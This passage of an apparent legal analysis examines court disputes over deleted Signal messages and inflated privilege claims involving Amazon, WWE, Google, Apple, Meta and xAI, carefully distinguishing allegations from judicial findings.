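Amazon (2024) gave the court a security reason for using Signal. Attackers hacked Bezos's phone in 2018, and by early 2019 the company understood that they worked for a foreign government. Bezos moved to Signal and other executives followed. Encryption protects a message in transit between two phones, but it does little against an attacker who is already inside one of them, as Bezos's attackers were. Deleting old messages limits what such an attacker can steal, so Signal's deletion timer was a sensible response to the hack.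 This is a better argument for the timer than the general popularity of encrypted apps.

Companies that have never been hacked also have reasons to delete messages. Hackers cannot steal or publish deleted messages. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and office chat contains a lot of it. Deletion also saves money on storage and, usually more, on lawyers to read what is stored. The FTC accepted that there was "nothing inherently problematic about using Signal", and Amazon noted that the U.S. Senate and the European Commission both endorse the app for work.

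None of this justifies leaving the timer on for relevant messages once a company has a duty to preserve them. The FTC quoted a federal court in Illinois, which in 2021 described disabling automatic deletion as "one of the most basic and simple functions" of preserving electronic evidence. A company worried about hackers can choose an encrypted app that can also keep records, as Amazon eventually did. It bought Wickr, a messaging app whose business version automatically retains the conversations of people under a litigation hold, and in March 2022 Zapolsky told executives how to install it. The change carried some security risk, because hackers could target an archive of executives' messages. But Amazon evidently accepted that risk, which makes it harder to defend its use of Signal's timer for almost three years after the FTC's letter.

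Amazon also made an argument about timing. The June 2019 letter named "online retail sales and distribution", which covers most of what the company does, and no business can put every employee on hold at once. That is a fair objection to preserving everyone's records, but a much weaker excuse for leaving out the chief executive, since a broad investigation is more likely than a narrow one to involve the person who makes the final decisions. Amazon replied that Bezos was already under hold in other matters and that its central systems were keeping his email, but those systems did not capture Signal messages.

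### Did the missing messages matter?

Amazon maintained that little of value could have been lost, because its managers do business in six-page memos, which it keeps, and it had given the FTC more than 1.7 million documents. Bezos testified that discussing anything of substance in a text or Signal message would be "akin to business malpractice". He used Signal for reminders, delicate personnel matters and occasional public relations problems. Andy Jassy, who succeeded him as chief executive, testified that he had chosen Signal for information that would be sensitive if somebody intercepted it. The two accounts are compatible, since a personnel dispute can be sensitive and have nothing to do with prices, but Jassy's makes it difficult to treat the messages as trivial.

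In its motion, the FTC gave only a few examples of the surviving messages. In one, Bertucci sent the antitrust article. In another, a public relations executive sent Bezos press coverage of Amazon's refusal to sell advertising to makers of competing devices. In a third, Dave Clark, who ran Amazon's logistics, told Bezos that a revised contract with the U.S. Postal Service was awaiting approval. None discussed the pricing rules. Amazon argued that if executives had discussed those rules on Signal, 2,900 screenshots or hours of testimony would have shown some sign of it. It said an equally logical explanation for the lack of evidence was that "such messages never existed".

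This argument deserves some weight, because busy people forget to set timers and a large body of relevant discussion would probably have left a few messages undeleted. But the executives had influenced which messages were kept. Bezos testified that he tried to use disappearing messages only for subjects outside the hold notices. The FTC lost nothing from him if he judged relevance correctly each time, but nobody can now read any relevant messages he misjudged. Google had left its employees to make the same kind of judgement, and Judge Donato held that this was not enough.

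### From the first motion to the finding of spoliation

In April 2024, the FTC asked Judge John Chun to order Amazon to hand over its hold notices and its instructions about messaging apps, but did not ask for a penalty. Such documents are ordinarily privileged, but some courts have ordered parties to produce them after a "preliminary showing of spoliation". The FTC said this showing required only a reason for concern that evidence had been lost.

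The two sides disagreed about what creates such a concern. The FTC relied on a California case in which a government official had shredded handwritten notes of daily meetings. The judge held that, without the notes, the court could not verify the government's claim that they were brief and insubstantial. Amazon cited an Ohio case in which the plaintiff had pointed to gaps in the documents it received and some ambiguous testimony, which the judge found insufficient. The difference between the cases favours the FTC, because the Ohio plaintiff was guessing that something had been deleted, whereas Signal's notices showed that Amazon's executives had deleted messages, and Amazon did not deny it.

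Chun nevertheless denied the motion on 9 July 2024. Law360 (2024) reported that he acknowledged the notices might eventually be necessary but thought the FTC should first question an Amazon representative under oath. The FTC had already questioned one in October 2022, before it sued, but learned nothing about the notices' contents because Amazon treated them as privileged.

At the end of January 2026 the FTC and the states asked for sanctions and added an accusation about meeting notes. MLex's *US FTC, states move for spoliation sanctions in Amazon antitrust case* (2026) quoted their claim that Amazon had a "years-long practice of deliberately deleting unedited 'raw' notes" of business meetings and had continued it after the duty to preserve began. Deleted notes, unlike deleted chats, leave an opponent at least a partial substitute if the company keeps an edited version, although the editor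 may have removed the passages the opponent most wants to see. Koenig's *FTC Says Bezos, Amazon Execs Hid Evidence Via Signal App* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted Judge Chun to assume that Amazon had used Signal to hide the "anticompetitive nature" of its rules.

Amazon called the accusations reckless and asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside lawyer or retired judge, to handle the dispute. In March it said that using Signal was "never" a regular business practice and that it had hidden nothing, according to Law360's running case summary, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. The FTC replied that Amazon had invented an "impossible-to-meet standard" for sanctions.

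Chun ruled on 29 April 2026 in a sealed order. MLex's *US FTC partially wins bid for spoliation sanctions against Amazon* (2026) reported that Chun granted the sanctions motion in part, granted in part a related request for documents about Amazon's communications policies, and refused a special master. In an order on the motion unsealed on 18 May, Chun found it "more likely than not that Amazon spoliated at least some evidence". But Chun declined to impose sanctions for the time being, as Wilts (2026) reported in *Judge says Amazon likely spoliated evidence but denies US FTC sanctions bid*.

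The finding still helps the FTC because Amazon can no longer plausibly tell Chun that all the lost messages were irrelevant. Chun would also have to find intent before drawing an adverse inference. He will try the case without a jury, so he can decide that after hearing the evidence, as Judges Mehta and Brinkema did.

Amazon and the FTC argued in the autumn over whether their trial could begin in late March 2027, because a California judge had called the January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). At the end of November, the trial was still set for 29 March (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). By that date, nearly eight years will have passed since the FTC's first letter, and witnesses will have to remember conversations that the app deleted as early as 2019.

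### Recklessness in Delaware, an overlooked log in California

A judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes and has no juries, was quicker to act. Shareholders of the wrestling company WWE had challenged its merger with the mixed martial arts promoter UFC. They claimed that Vince McMahon, WWE's co-founder, had manipulated the sale to keep control, rejecting higher offers for a deal with Ari Emanuel, a longtime friend who ran UFC's owner, Endeavor. On 27 May 2026 the judge found that McMahon and other WWE leaders "acted recklessly" in allowing Signal messages about the merger to be deleted. Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Leaders Sanctioned for Deleting Signal Messages* (2026) reported that the judge would presume a limited set of facts to be true at the trial, then twelve days away.

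With this kind of presumption, the judge treats particular facts as established, or at least requires the company to disprove them. This is more precise than inviting a jury to suppose that the missing messages were bad for the company. The judge could be wrong, though, because they must decide which facts the messages would have supported without seeing the messages. Limiting the presumption to a few facts reduces that risk.

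Delaware's state courts apply their own rules, and in a federal court recklessness would not have been enough for an adverse inference. In a federal case in California, Meta sued BrandTotal, an advertising analytics company, which then failed to preserve a log held in software from the security firm Rapid7. According to the law firm Sidley, Chief Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero found in 2022 that Meta had proved the basic elements of spoliation under Rule 37(e) but not the intent required for an adverse inference. He thought it plausible that BrandTotal had simply overlooked the log while preserving more obvious sources.

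That explanation is less plausible when the company's general counsel uses the app. A server log can go unnoticed in a system that few people open, but a person using disappearing messages sees a countdown on every one. Executives who keep using them after receiving a hold notice have at least had the chance to realise that they are deleting something they should keep. They may still honestly believe that the messages are irrelevant, so knowing about the timer does not by itself prove intent.

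These cases are few and their facts differ, but the amount of evidence lost does not seem to explain the outcomes. Donato penalised Google after finding intent, and the Delaware judge penalised WWE's leaders after finding recklessness, which was enough in that court. Spero found only negligence. Chun found spoliation but postponed deciding on sanctions. A company's risk of sanctions therefore depends heavily on the court and on what its opponents can prove about its state of mind.

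Signal's notices help prove that state of mind because they show that messages were deleted, who was in the conversation and when the timer changed. Lawyers can compare those times with the dates of hold notices, meetings and news stories. Several timers switched on within hours of a regulator's letters would be strong evidence of intent, while timers unchanged since before the investigation would fit an ordinary security habit. AI could compare the dates across hundreds of conversations far faster than people can, if the company kept the phones and handed over the surrounding records.

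The notices are much less useful for proving the underlying case. If the FTC wants to show why Amazon adopted a pricing rule, a record that two executives set a timer that week only helps it decide whom to question and perhaps what to ask. Amazon's memos may give the official reasons. The FTC cited another Illinois ruling, in which the court called unguarded messages on an encrypted app "irreplaceable". That is probably right for candid remarks, because executives who know that lawyers will read their memos have good reason to leave such remarks out.

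## Court findings on privilege claims by Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta

A company that withholds a message as privileged still keeps it, so an opponent may eventually read it, unlike a Signal message whose timer has run out. In July 2025, Judge Chun rebuked Amazon over its privilege claims in the FTC's lawsuit about its Prime subscription service. Nine months later, he found that Amazon had probably destroyed evidence in the FTC's antitrust case. Judges have also criticised privilege claims by Google and Apple, and a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta to hand over accounts of its lawyers' advice about research on teenagers. Some of these criticisms are formal findings, but others are remarks at a hearing, and several of the most serious accusations remain unproven.

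### How an ordinary email becomes privileged

The FTC was investigating whether Amazon had tricked customers into joining Prime. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington quoted several documents that Amazon had first withheld and later released. They make it possible to trace how an employee's business message came to be withheld from the FTC.

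In an email chain with the subject line "Prime Customer Confusion", a non-lawyer employee added an in-house lawyer to "mak[e] it P&C", which presumably stands for privileged and confidential. Chun saw no legal advice in the chain and no request for any. In another document, an employee told a colleague that anything about accidental sign-ups was P&C "because of the subscription clarity issues". The same employee complained that "P&Cing docs sucks" because it meant "a lot of adding lawyers to threads" and making several redacted versions of each document.

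Months or years later, lawyers review the company's files for a lawsuit. A reviewer with thousands of messages to read sees a lawyer's name and a privilege label, and withholds the message. Checking whether the label was applied honestly takes much longer than adding it did, because the reviewer may have to find out what anyone asked the lawyer. The reviewer also has more reason to fear releasing a privileged message, which may give away legal advice, than withholding an ordinary one, which usually has no consequences for the company unless the other side objects.

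The company then describes the message in its privilege log. Jamil Ghani, an Amazon executive and one of the defendants, had sent colleagues a news article about the FTC's questions on Prime and told them to be "diligent" about "marking docs and emails". Amazon logged this email as "[d]iscussing or relating to legal advice regarding Amazon's company policies". Chun found no legal advice in it, and the log entry gave no sign that it was about a news story. Ghani denied in a deposition having told anyone to mark documents as privileged regardless of whether they were seeking legal advice. The email does not prove the denial false, because being diligent could mean marking only the documents that qualified. But the FTC's lawyers would have wanted to ask about it, and the agency said it had relied on Amazon's log when it questioned key witnesses.

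An opponent who distrusts a privilege log has to decide which entries to challenge without seeing the documents. In its dispute with Apple, Epic Games told the court that it could not judge how useful the documents were or whether Apple's claims were sound, and that it was relying on the "limited information" in Apple's log. Federal courts on the West Coast require a company to justify its privilege claims document by document. The rule is meant to stop companies from withholding documents in bulk, but it also means that an opponent may have to challenge thousands of entries separately.

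A company can also abandon a privilege claim shortly before a judge rules on it. The FTC had challenged Amazon's withholding of documents about a May 2021 Prime team meeting that two in-house lawyers attended. According to an earlier order in the same case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com Inc*, Amazon reclassified one of the disputed documents as not privileged and produced it, so Chun no longer needed to review it. Dropping a bad claim is the right thing to do, but it also leaves the opponent without a ruling to use against similar claims.

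### Amazon's 69,909 documents

Amazon gave the FTC 29,998 documents during the Prime investigation, which began in March 2021. In October 2022 an in-house Amazon lawyer certified under penalty of perjury that the company's privilege logs set out the basis for withholding the rest. The FTC sued in June 2023. In January and April 2024 it asked Amazon to review the logs again, partly because they listed documents that an in-house lawyer had received but apparently never answered.

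Amazon's outside lawyer replied that the FTC misunderstood how in-house lawyers work. The lawyer argued that they often give advice in meetings and on calls, and that advice from an earlier email may carry through into later ones, so a lawyer's silence does not show that a message was unprivileged. The lawyer added that Amazon had already produced thousands of documents with some sign of privilege, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide them. These points are reasonable for privilege logs in general, but Amazon's own later review weakened them for this one. About a year later, Amazon rechecked the log, withdrew its privilege claims over 91% of it and produced 69,909 documents, more than twice as many as the FTC had received in the whole investigation. The documents arrived between April and 22 May 2025. Discovery closed on 25 April, and the trial was due in September.

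Amazon abandoned about ten claims for each one it kept. Any review of this size will contain honest mistakes, and not every withdrawn claim was necessarily wrong, since a company may give up some defensible claims to end an argument. But although Amazon told Chun that separating business advice from legal advice was "especially difficult", it did not explain any of the close calls it had supposedly faced.

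In June 2025, Chun (2025) gave the FTC most of what it wanted, including 90 more days of discovery and its legal fees and costs for the extra work. Amazon had to ask the court for protection from any new request it thought was unrelated to the late documents. The company had already agreed to most of these terms. The FTC also sought a finding of bad faith, which it argued could expose Amazon to another $400 million in redress for subscribers, according to Courthouse News' *FTC urges judge to hold Amazon in 'bad faith' for withholding evidence* (2025). At a hearing in July, Chun asked why the agency had not already been "made whole", according to Riley's *Amazon Judge Presses FTC On Bid For 'Bad Faith' Finding* (2025).

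Eight days later, Chun found by clear and convincing evidence that Amazon's conduct was "tantamount to bad faith" and apparently sought a tactical advantage. He admonished the company and its lawyers and warned of heavier sanctions if it happened again, but ordered nothing more. This was fair to the FTC, which had received the documents and time to use them, but it was a weak deterrent because Amazon paid for little beyond the extra work it had caused.

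In one of the released emails, an in-house lawyer told employees to delete the slides from a meeting about "unintentional Prime sign-ups" and to confirm by email that they had done so. Her reasons were the slides' "sensitive content and lack of Privileged & Confidential markings". The slides contained no legal advice. At least one copy evidently survived, since Chun read it. He did not decide whether the instruction breached a duty to preserve evidence. The lawyer treated the missing label as a reason to delete the slides, which suggests that Amazon would have kept and withheld them if they had been labelled.

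In early 2026 the FTC also accused Amazon of improper privilege claims in the antitrust case. Amazon denied the accusation, according to Law360. That June, Chun asked both sides how he should take privilege into account when reading disputed documents, according to Law360's *FTC, Amazon Must Answer Attorney-Client Privilege Questions*. His question did not resolve the accusation, and his finding of near bad faith applies only to the Prime case.

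### Google's "Communicate with Care"

The Justice Department accused Google of training employees to do what some of Amazon's staff did. In March 2022 it asked Judge Mehta to sanction Google over "Communicate with Care", a training programme that began in 2016, according to ABA Journal's *Google gamed attorney-client privilege, DOJ says in sanctions motion*. The department alleged that Google had directed employees to add signs of privilege to all written communications about its search distribution agreements, the contracts at the centre of the case. It said employees copied in a lawyer, attached a privilege label and asked for advice "when no advice was actually needed", and that the lawyers often did not reply.

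Google answered that this was standard guidance for a large company. In the training, it told employees that a label does not make a document privileged, and advised them to consider how an email would look in *The New York Times*. According to the filings collected by Edelman, the plaintiffs in the advertising technology case said the same training gave "detailed instructions on how to craft an email that will appear" to be privileged. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a course can state the law correctly and also supply a template that encourages people to get round it.

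Lawyers' failure to reply to emails is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, since a lawyer may answer by phone, as Amazon's counsel pointed out. One unanswered email proves very little, but a long series of them, all containing the same generic request, would be hard to explain.

Some of the labels may have a more innocent explanation. Pichai testified at the Play Store trial that he had marked emails as privileged to signal that they were confidential. Many people probably use the word this loosely, and doing so is not evidence of a plan to deceive a court. But even the chief executive's labels were unreliable, and a reviewer who trusted them would have withheld ordinary business emails.

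The three judges in the chat disputes also heard about the training, but none imposed a separate penalty for misuse of privilege. The training was part of the record when Judge Donato considered the deleted chats, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Let's Not Just Chat About It*, but his sanctions were for the chats. Mehta called the email practice "eyebrow raising" but probably not sanctionable, according to ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising,'*. The plaintiffs later accused Google of "flagrant misuse of the attorney-client privilege", according to JD Supra's *This Week in eDiscovery*, but Mehta did not sanction the company.

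Judge Brinkema used the strongest language, calling Google's conduct a "clear abuse" of the privilege and "absolutely inappropriate and improper" at a pretrial hearing in August 2024. No sanction followed. There is good evidence that Google's employees over-labelled their emails, but the Justice Department's larger claim, that Google directed a company-wide scheme of false requests for legal advice, did not lead to a penalty.

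Some employees evidently thought privilege and deletion served the same purpose. Danielle Romain also wrote, in her message objecting to chat history, that she wanted to have the discussion "under privilege".

### Apple's presentations about a court order

In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. Apple then charged a 27% commission on those purchases, compared with its usual 30% inside an app. It knew that developers would spend more than the difference on processing the payments themselves. Epic said this defeated the purpose of the order. In May 2024 the court told Apple to produce all its internal documents about how it had decided to comply.

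Apple produced 95,000 documents and withheld another 57,000, more than a third of the total, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. It argued that privilege covered many of them. In December 2024, magistrate judge Thomas Hixson criticised Apple for stretching its privilege arguments too far.

On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court. 9to5Mac's *Tech groups back Apple in fight over attorney–client privilege limits* reported that she also refused to remove certain records from the case, including email chains with in-house lawyers, and remarked that adding a lawyer's name to a document was not enough to make it privileged. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reviewed her findings and upheld the contempt ruling that December. Gonzalez Rogers had found that Apple "hid its decision-making process from the Court" and gave pretextual reasons for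 its choices. Apple had justified its commission with a consultant's report from January 2024, but the evidence suggested that it had chosen the rate the previous July. Its employees had also discussed how to make a warning to customers "scarier", and chose "external website" because it "sounds scary".

It is less clear how much of this evidence Apple had tried to withhold. In its privilege argument on appeal, Apple discussed only two documents in detail, both presentations about how to respond to the court order. One included a screenshot of the order and the other listed its requirements. Apple argued that the order had prompted both presentations and that the judges should apply the D.C. Circuit's looser test for documents with more than one purpose.

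The Ninth Circuit did not think the case was close enough for the choice of test to matter. The slides about the order merely introduced the presentations, and the slides that followed compared the options by their effect on Apple's revenue. Some passages contained legal advice, but Apple had already been able to redact them. A document was not privileged just because a court order had prompted it. This limit matters because laws or orders prompt much of what a regulated company does. If that were enough for privilege, a company could keep nearly every compliance decision secret.

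After the contempt ruling, Epic was still objecting to documents that Apple wanted to withhold in full. It limited its objections to those that might "meaningfully supplement" the evidence, acknowledging that similar documents had become less useful now that the hearings were over. This saved everyone time and was sensible, but it meant that Epic did not get to read everything. It also shows how a doubtful privilege claim can succeed without any judge upholding it.

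In the contempt dispute, the Ninth Circuit found that a permanent ban on any commission was punitive and sent that part back to Gonzalez Rogers. It refused to rehear the case in March 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The Supreme Court then agreed to consider whether a judge may hold a company in contempt for violating an order's "spirit", as MLex's *US Supreme Court to review Epic Games-Apple injunction compliance dispute* (2026) reported. It did not take up privilege. The case was still pending in late November, when *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) described the states' support for Epic. A win for Apple on contempt would not by itself make the two presentations privileged.

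### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

The Amazon and Apple rulings were about business documents that the companies had treated as legal ones. In Meta's case, lawyers apparently gave legal advice, and the dispute was over its purpose. Meta's case is the most relevant of the four to safety research because the advice concerned what researchers should study, write down and show to executives.

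The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Among the documents Meta produced were four in which its researchers discussed advice from company lawyers. The District pointed out that the documents might be privileged, and Meta claimed them back. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read them privately before ruling in October 2025. In her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Williams described their contents:

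- In two documents, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it.
- A third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which researchers had planned to give to executives.

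The four documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing combined federal lawsuits over its effects on young people. In each, the researchers described the lawyers' advice. They may have misunderstood it, but Meta did not dispute the accuracy of their accounts.

Williams rejected the District's arguments that Meta had lost its privilege through an inadequate log or through an executive's public denial that the company buried research it disliked. She assumed that the documents were generally privileged but applied the crime-fraud exception. She held that there was probable cause to believe Meta had sought and followed legal advice "to obfuscate its potential liability" in the federal litigation, and ordered the company to produce the documents within seven days.

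Williams found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for belief, which is a much lower standard than proof at trial. She stated in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. She also relied on a broad version of the exception, which covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system" as well as crime and fraud. She did not find that anyone had destroyed research data. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That could be true even if lawyers had findings removed from a report, since the data might remain on a server. But someone who read only the report would have no reason to ask for the data.

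Another judge disagreed about what appears to be the same evidence. In January 2026, a federal judge in California overseeing discovery in the youth cases held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, as Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed in support of Meta in the D.C. case, cites that order by a title that refers to "Four Meta Documents", so they were probably the same four. Williams refused to reconsider her decision, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Beasley Allen. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene because she had made no "clear and indisputable error", as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported. That test is hard to meet, so the court's refusal does not mean that the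 appeals judges agreed with Williams.

The researchers' messages described removing a sound finding because investigators might use it. Concerns about accuracy and access to legal advice don't justify that, though they are good reasons to be careful when judging lawyers' involvement in research. A lawyer who tells a researcher to "limit" a claim may be correcting an overstatement. If a survey finds that unhappy teenagers use Instagram more, a draft that says Instagram made them unhappy needs editing, whether a lawyer or a statistician notices. Companies might also do less safety research if they expected every discussion with a lawyer about it to become evidence.

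A similar accusation came up in August 2026, at a federal jury trial over states' claims that Meta had hidden the harms of social media. The states revealed that in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to minimise his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri answered, "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. The presentation resembles the one in the fourth D.C. document but may not be the same one. The states' evidence and Mosseri's answer are not court findings, and they may never lead to one, since news of a settlement between Meta and the states appeared alongside ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026).

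If the states' account is right, the removal limited both what Mosseri knew and what an opponent could later prove he knew. An executive who has not seen the data can truthfully deny knowing about it, but cannot act on it. In *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, Bell (2026) described the removal as employees limiting Mosseri's exposure to the data. Any company that studies the risks of its own products could do the same, including an AI developer whose researchers test a model before release.

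The tobacco industry is the best-known precedent. In 2006, after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler found that Philip Morris and other cigarette companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking, and that their lawyers had been central to the deception. The lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted scientific papers, and helped the companies hide documents behind baseless privilege claims. Kessler's findings rested on a full trial and a vast collection of documents, whereas Williams had four documents and decided only whether there was probable cause. The tobacco case is evidence that lawyers can help keep research on a product's dangers from the public for a long time, but it does not establish that Meta's lawyers did so.

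### When the claim is sound

Williams's ruling also contains one of the better arguments for privilege. She quoted a remark attributed to the lawyer Elihu Root that about half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". The Supreme Court's reasoning in Upjohn also applies to an engineer who suspects that a product breaks the law and asks the company's lawyer about it in writing. The public benefits if the lawyer then stops the release.

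Judges have upheld privilege claims, including claims by companies they have criticised. Mehta found in June 2023 that Google's litigation-hold memos were privileged, although the plaintiffs argued that Google had waived the protection by relying on them, according to Sidley's *United States v. Google LLC*. In a separate case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to a Meta document because the plaintiffs had not shown that the alleged crime was still being planned or carried out when Meta created it.

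The disputes that reach a judge are also a biased sample, because opponents challenge the entries that look suspicious and accurate privilege logs don't get news coverage. Amazon's 91% is therefore a poor guide to how often companies over-claim, but it shows that a log can be mostly wrong for years while a lawyer vouches for it under oath.

### Withheld documents and deleted ones

A wrongful privilege claim is usually reversible because the document still exists. A judge who doubts the claim can read the document, as Williams did, and order the company to produce it. Amazon could hand over 69,909 documents in 2025 because it still had them, but no judge could read Google's deleted chats or order Google to produce them.

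A privilege claim also leaves a record in the log, and even a poor log lets an opponent look for patterns, such as one lawyer who appears on hundreds of emails but never writes any. AI tools that classify privileged documents could help with the search, but they cannot recover what the company left out of its descriptions. A pattern is only a reason to ask a judge to review the documents.

A party challenging a privilege claim still has to know which documents to ask for. The District of Columbia had an unusual advantage in its dispute with Meta because its lawyers had already read the four documents and could tell Williams roughly what was in them. If Meta had withheld them from the start and described them the way Amazon described Ghani's email, the District might have overlooked those entries among thousands of others. The FTC, which had no such advantage, complained about Amazon's log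 in January 2024 and waited more than a year for the documents. By then it had already questioned key witnesses.

Neither remedy works well for research that never took place. If a lawyer persuades a company to cancel a study, there are no results to preserve, log or hand over. The only evidence that anyone proposed the study may be the messages in which employees discussed the lawyer's objections, and the company can claim privilege over those.

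## Allegations and rulings about AI developers' own evidence

AI developers already face accusations much like those against Google and Amazon. Opponents in lawsuits over chatbots, copyright and trade secrets have accused xAI, the maker of Grok, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of destroying or concealing evidence. Judges have decided only some of these disputes, so much of the evidence is weaker than the findings against Google.

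The court papers contain sworn statements, allegations and findings. A sworn statement is a witness's account given under penalty of perjury. It counts as evidence, though the witness may be mistaken or biased, and the other side may not yet have had a chance to question them. An allegation is what a party's lawyers assert in a brief, using the facts that help their client. A finding is a judge's conclusion after hearing both sides. Judges also often order parties to produce documents, normally because the documents are relevant, not because anyone hid them.

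### xAI's disappearing messages

In August 2025 two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp. and xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They claimed that Apple had unlawfully shut out Grok by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction of documents" and asked the court for a remedy. OpenAI's main evidence was a sworn statement by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025.

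In that statement, he described disappearing messages as "the default way to communicate within the company". John Hering, an investor in xAI, told him to follow the practice as soon as he joined. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, and that staff used email much less than at any other company in his 25-year career. He communicated with Musk about business only on Signal and XChat, X's own encrypted messaging service, and Musk set the messages to delete themselves within a week. They discussed xAI's strategy and finances, and how Grok compared with OpenAI's products. Timers were shorter for more sensitive information. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although Musk and xAI were suing OpenAI in a separate case throughout his time there.

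The witness now works for OpenAI, so he has a reason to favour it. But as a finance chief, he would have taken part in many of the conversations that matter in a suit over lost business, and he risks prosecution if he lies. Musk's public posts support a small part of the witness's account. He urged people to use Signal in January 2021 and praised XChat's "vanishing messages" in June 2025, though neither post shows how xAI's staff discussed business. The executives' phones might provide better confirmation. If they still hold Signal's timer notices, as Amazon executives' phones did, a lawyer could check who set a one-week timer and when.

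OpenAI's lawyers went beyond the passages they quoted when they concluded, from the witness's remark about shorter timers, that xAI's employees had recognised the "litigation sensitivity" of certain messages. The sensitive information that a finance chief handles includes salaries and fundraising terms, which a company would want to protect from leaks whether or not it expected a lawsuit. The witness also said that Musk preferred short timers "to ensure that communications were not preserved". If a judge believes this, the deletions were deliberate, but OpenAI would still have to show that Musk meant to keep the messages from an opponent in litigation before the court could impose the severe measures in Rule 37(e). Google relied on a similar distinction before Judge Donato, who ruled against it after hearing its witnesses.

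It is also debatable when the duty to preserve evidence began. OpenAI dates it from 10 June 2024, when Apple announced the ChatGPT deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. That seems early, because a threat to ban devices is not a threat to sue. Musk publicly promised "immediate legal action" only in August 2025, after the witness had left. But plaintiffs decide when to sue, and Musk's companies, which are seeking billions in damages, presumably began preparing before he posted about it. The earlier case against OpenAI also required Musk's side to keep relevant messages in the spring of 2025, though a judge would have to decide whether that helps OpenAI in Texas.

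In November 2025 OpenAI asked X and xAI to admit that their executives and employees had used disappearing messages for matters relevant to the lawsuit. xAI marked its answers confidential, so they are known mainly from OpenAI's description. The companies first objected that the question was irrelevant. On 31 December they denied it, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. This denial reveals very little, because the companies would be unaware of such messages whether nobody had sent any or a timer had erased them. The companies could have asked their executives whether they used Signal for business, and OpenAI complained that nothing in the answer indicated that they had asked.

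OpenAI wanted the judge to treat the question as admitted, order the companies to stop using disappearing messages for business, and appoint a neutral expert to investigate. It deferred any request for heavier sanctions but mentioned dismissal, which would end the companies' own lawsuit. When 9to5Mac published *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*, the court had not ruled and neither side had commented publicly. Separate orders in May and June dealt with which of Musk's accounts the companies had to search. The accusation of destroying evidence is therefore best treated as an allegation supported by one sworn witness.

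OpenAI quoted two judicial findings about Musk's messages from other cases. In October 2022, when Twitter was suing Musk in Delaware to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court found it "likely" that Musk's custodians had let Signal automatically delete relevant messages, and that those messages were "irretrievably lost". Musk bought Twitter later that month, so the case never went to trial, where the loss could have counted against him. In September 2025, the judge in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's California lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, found that Musk's lawyers had "not been transparent" about their document productions and that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with his text messages.

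The Delaware finding concerns deletion, but it dates from before xAI existed. Messages were also missing in the California case, though the court did not establish that anyone destroyed them. Neither finding proves what xAI's staff did in 2025. But they make it harder for Musk to argue that he did not know about the problem, because a court had told his side three years earlier that Signal's timer had probably deleted evidence.

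### Work messages in somebody else's account

In a filing quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026), OpenAI said that by late May 2026 X and xAI had produced ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages. Timers may have erased the messages, or the companies may have been searching in the wrong places, though there may be other explanations.

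Magistrate Judge Hal Ray had already addressed the second possibility on 13 May, when he ordered the companies to produce relevant documents from Musk's accounts at SpaceX and Tesla, two other companies Musk runs (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). The companies' lawyers said at the hearing that they were still working through XChat and text messages, and Ray gave them until 3 June to finish. Some XChat messages may therefore have survived, but this does not show how many were lost.

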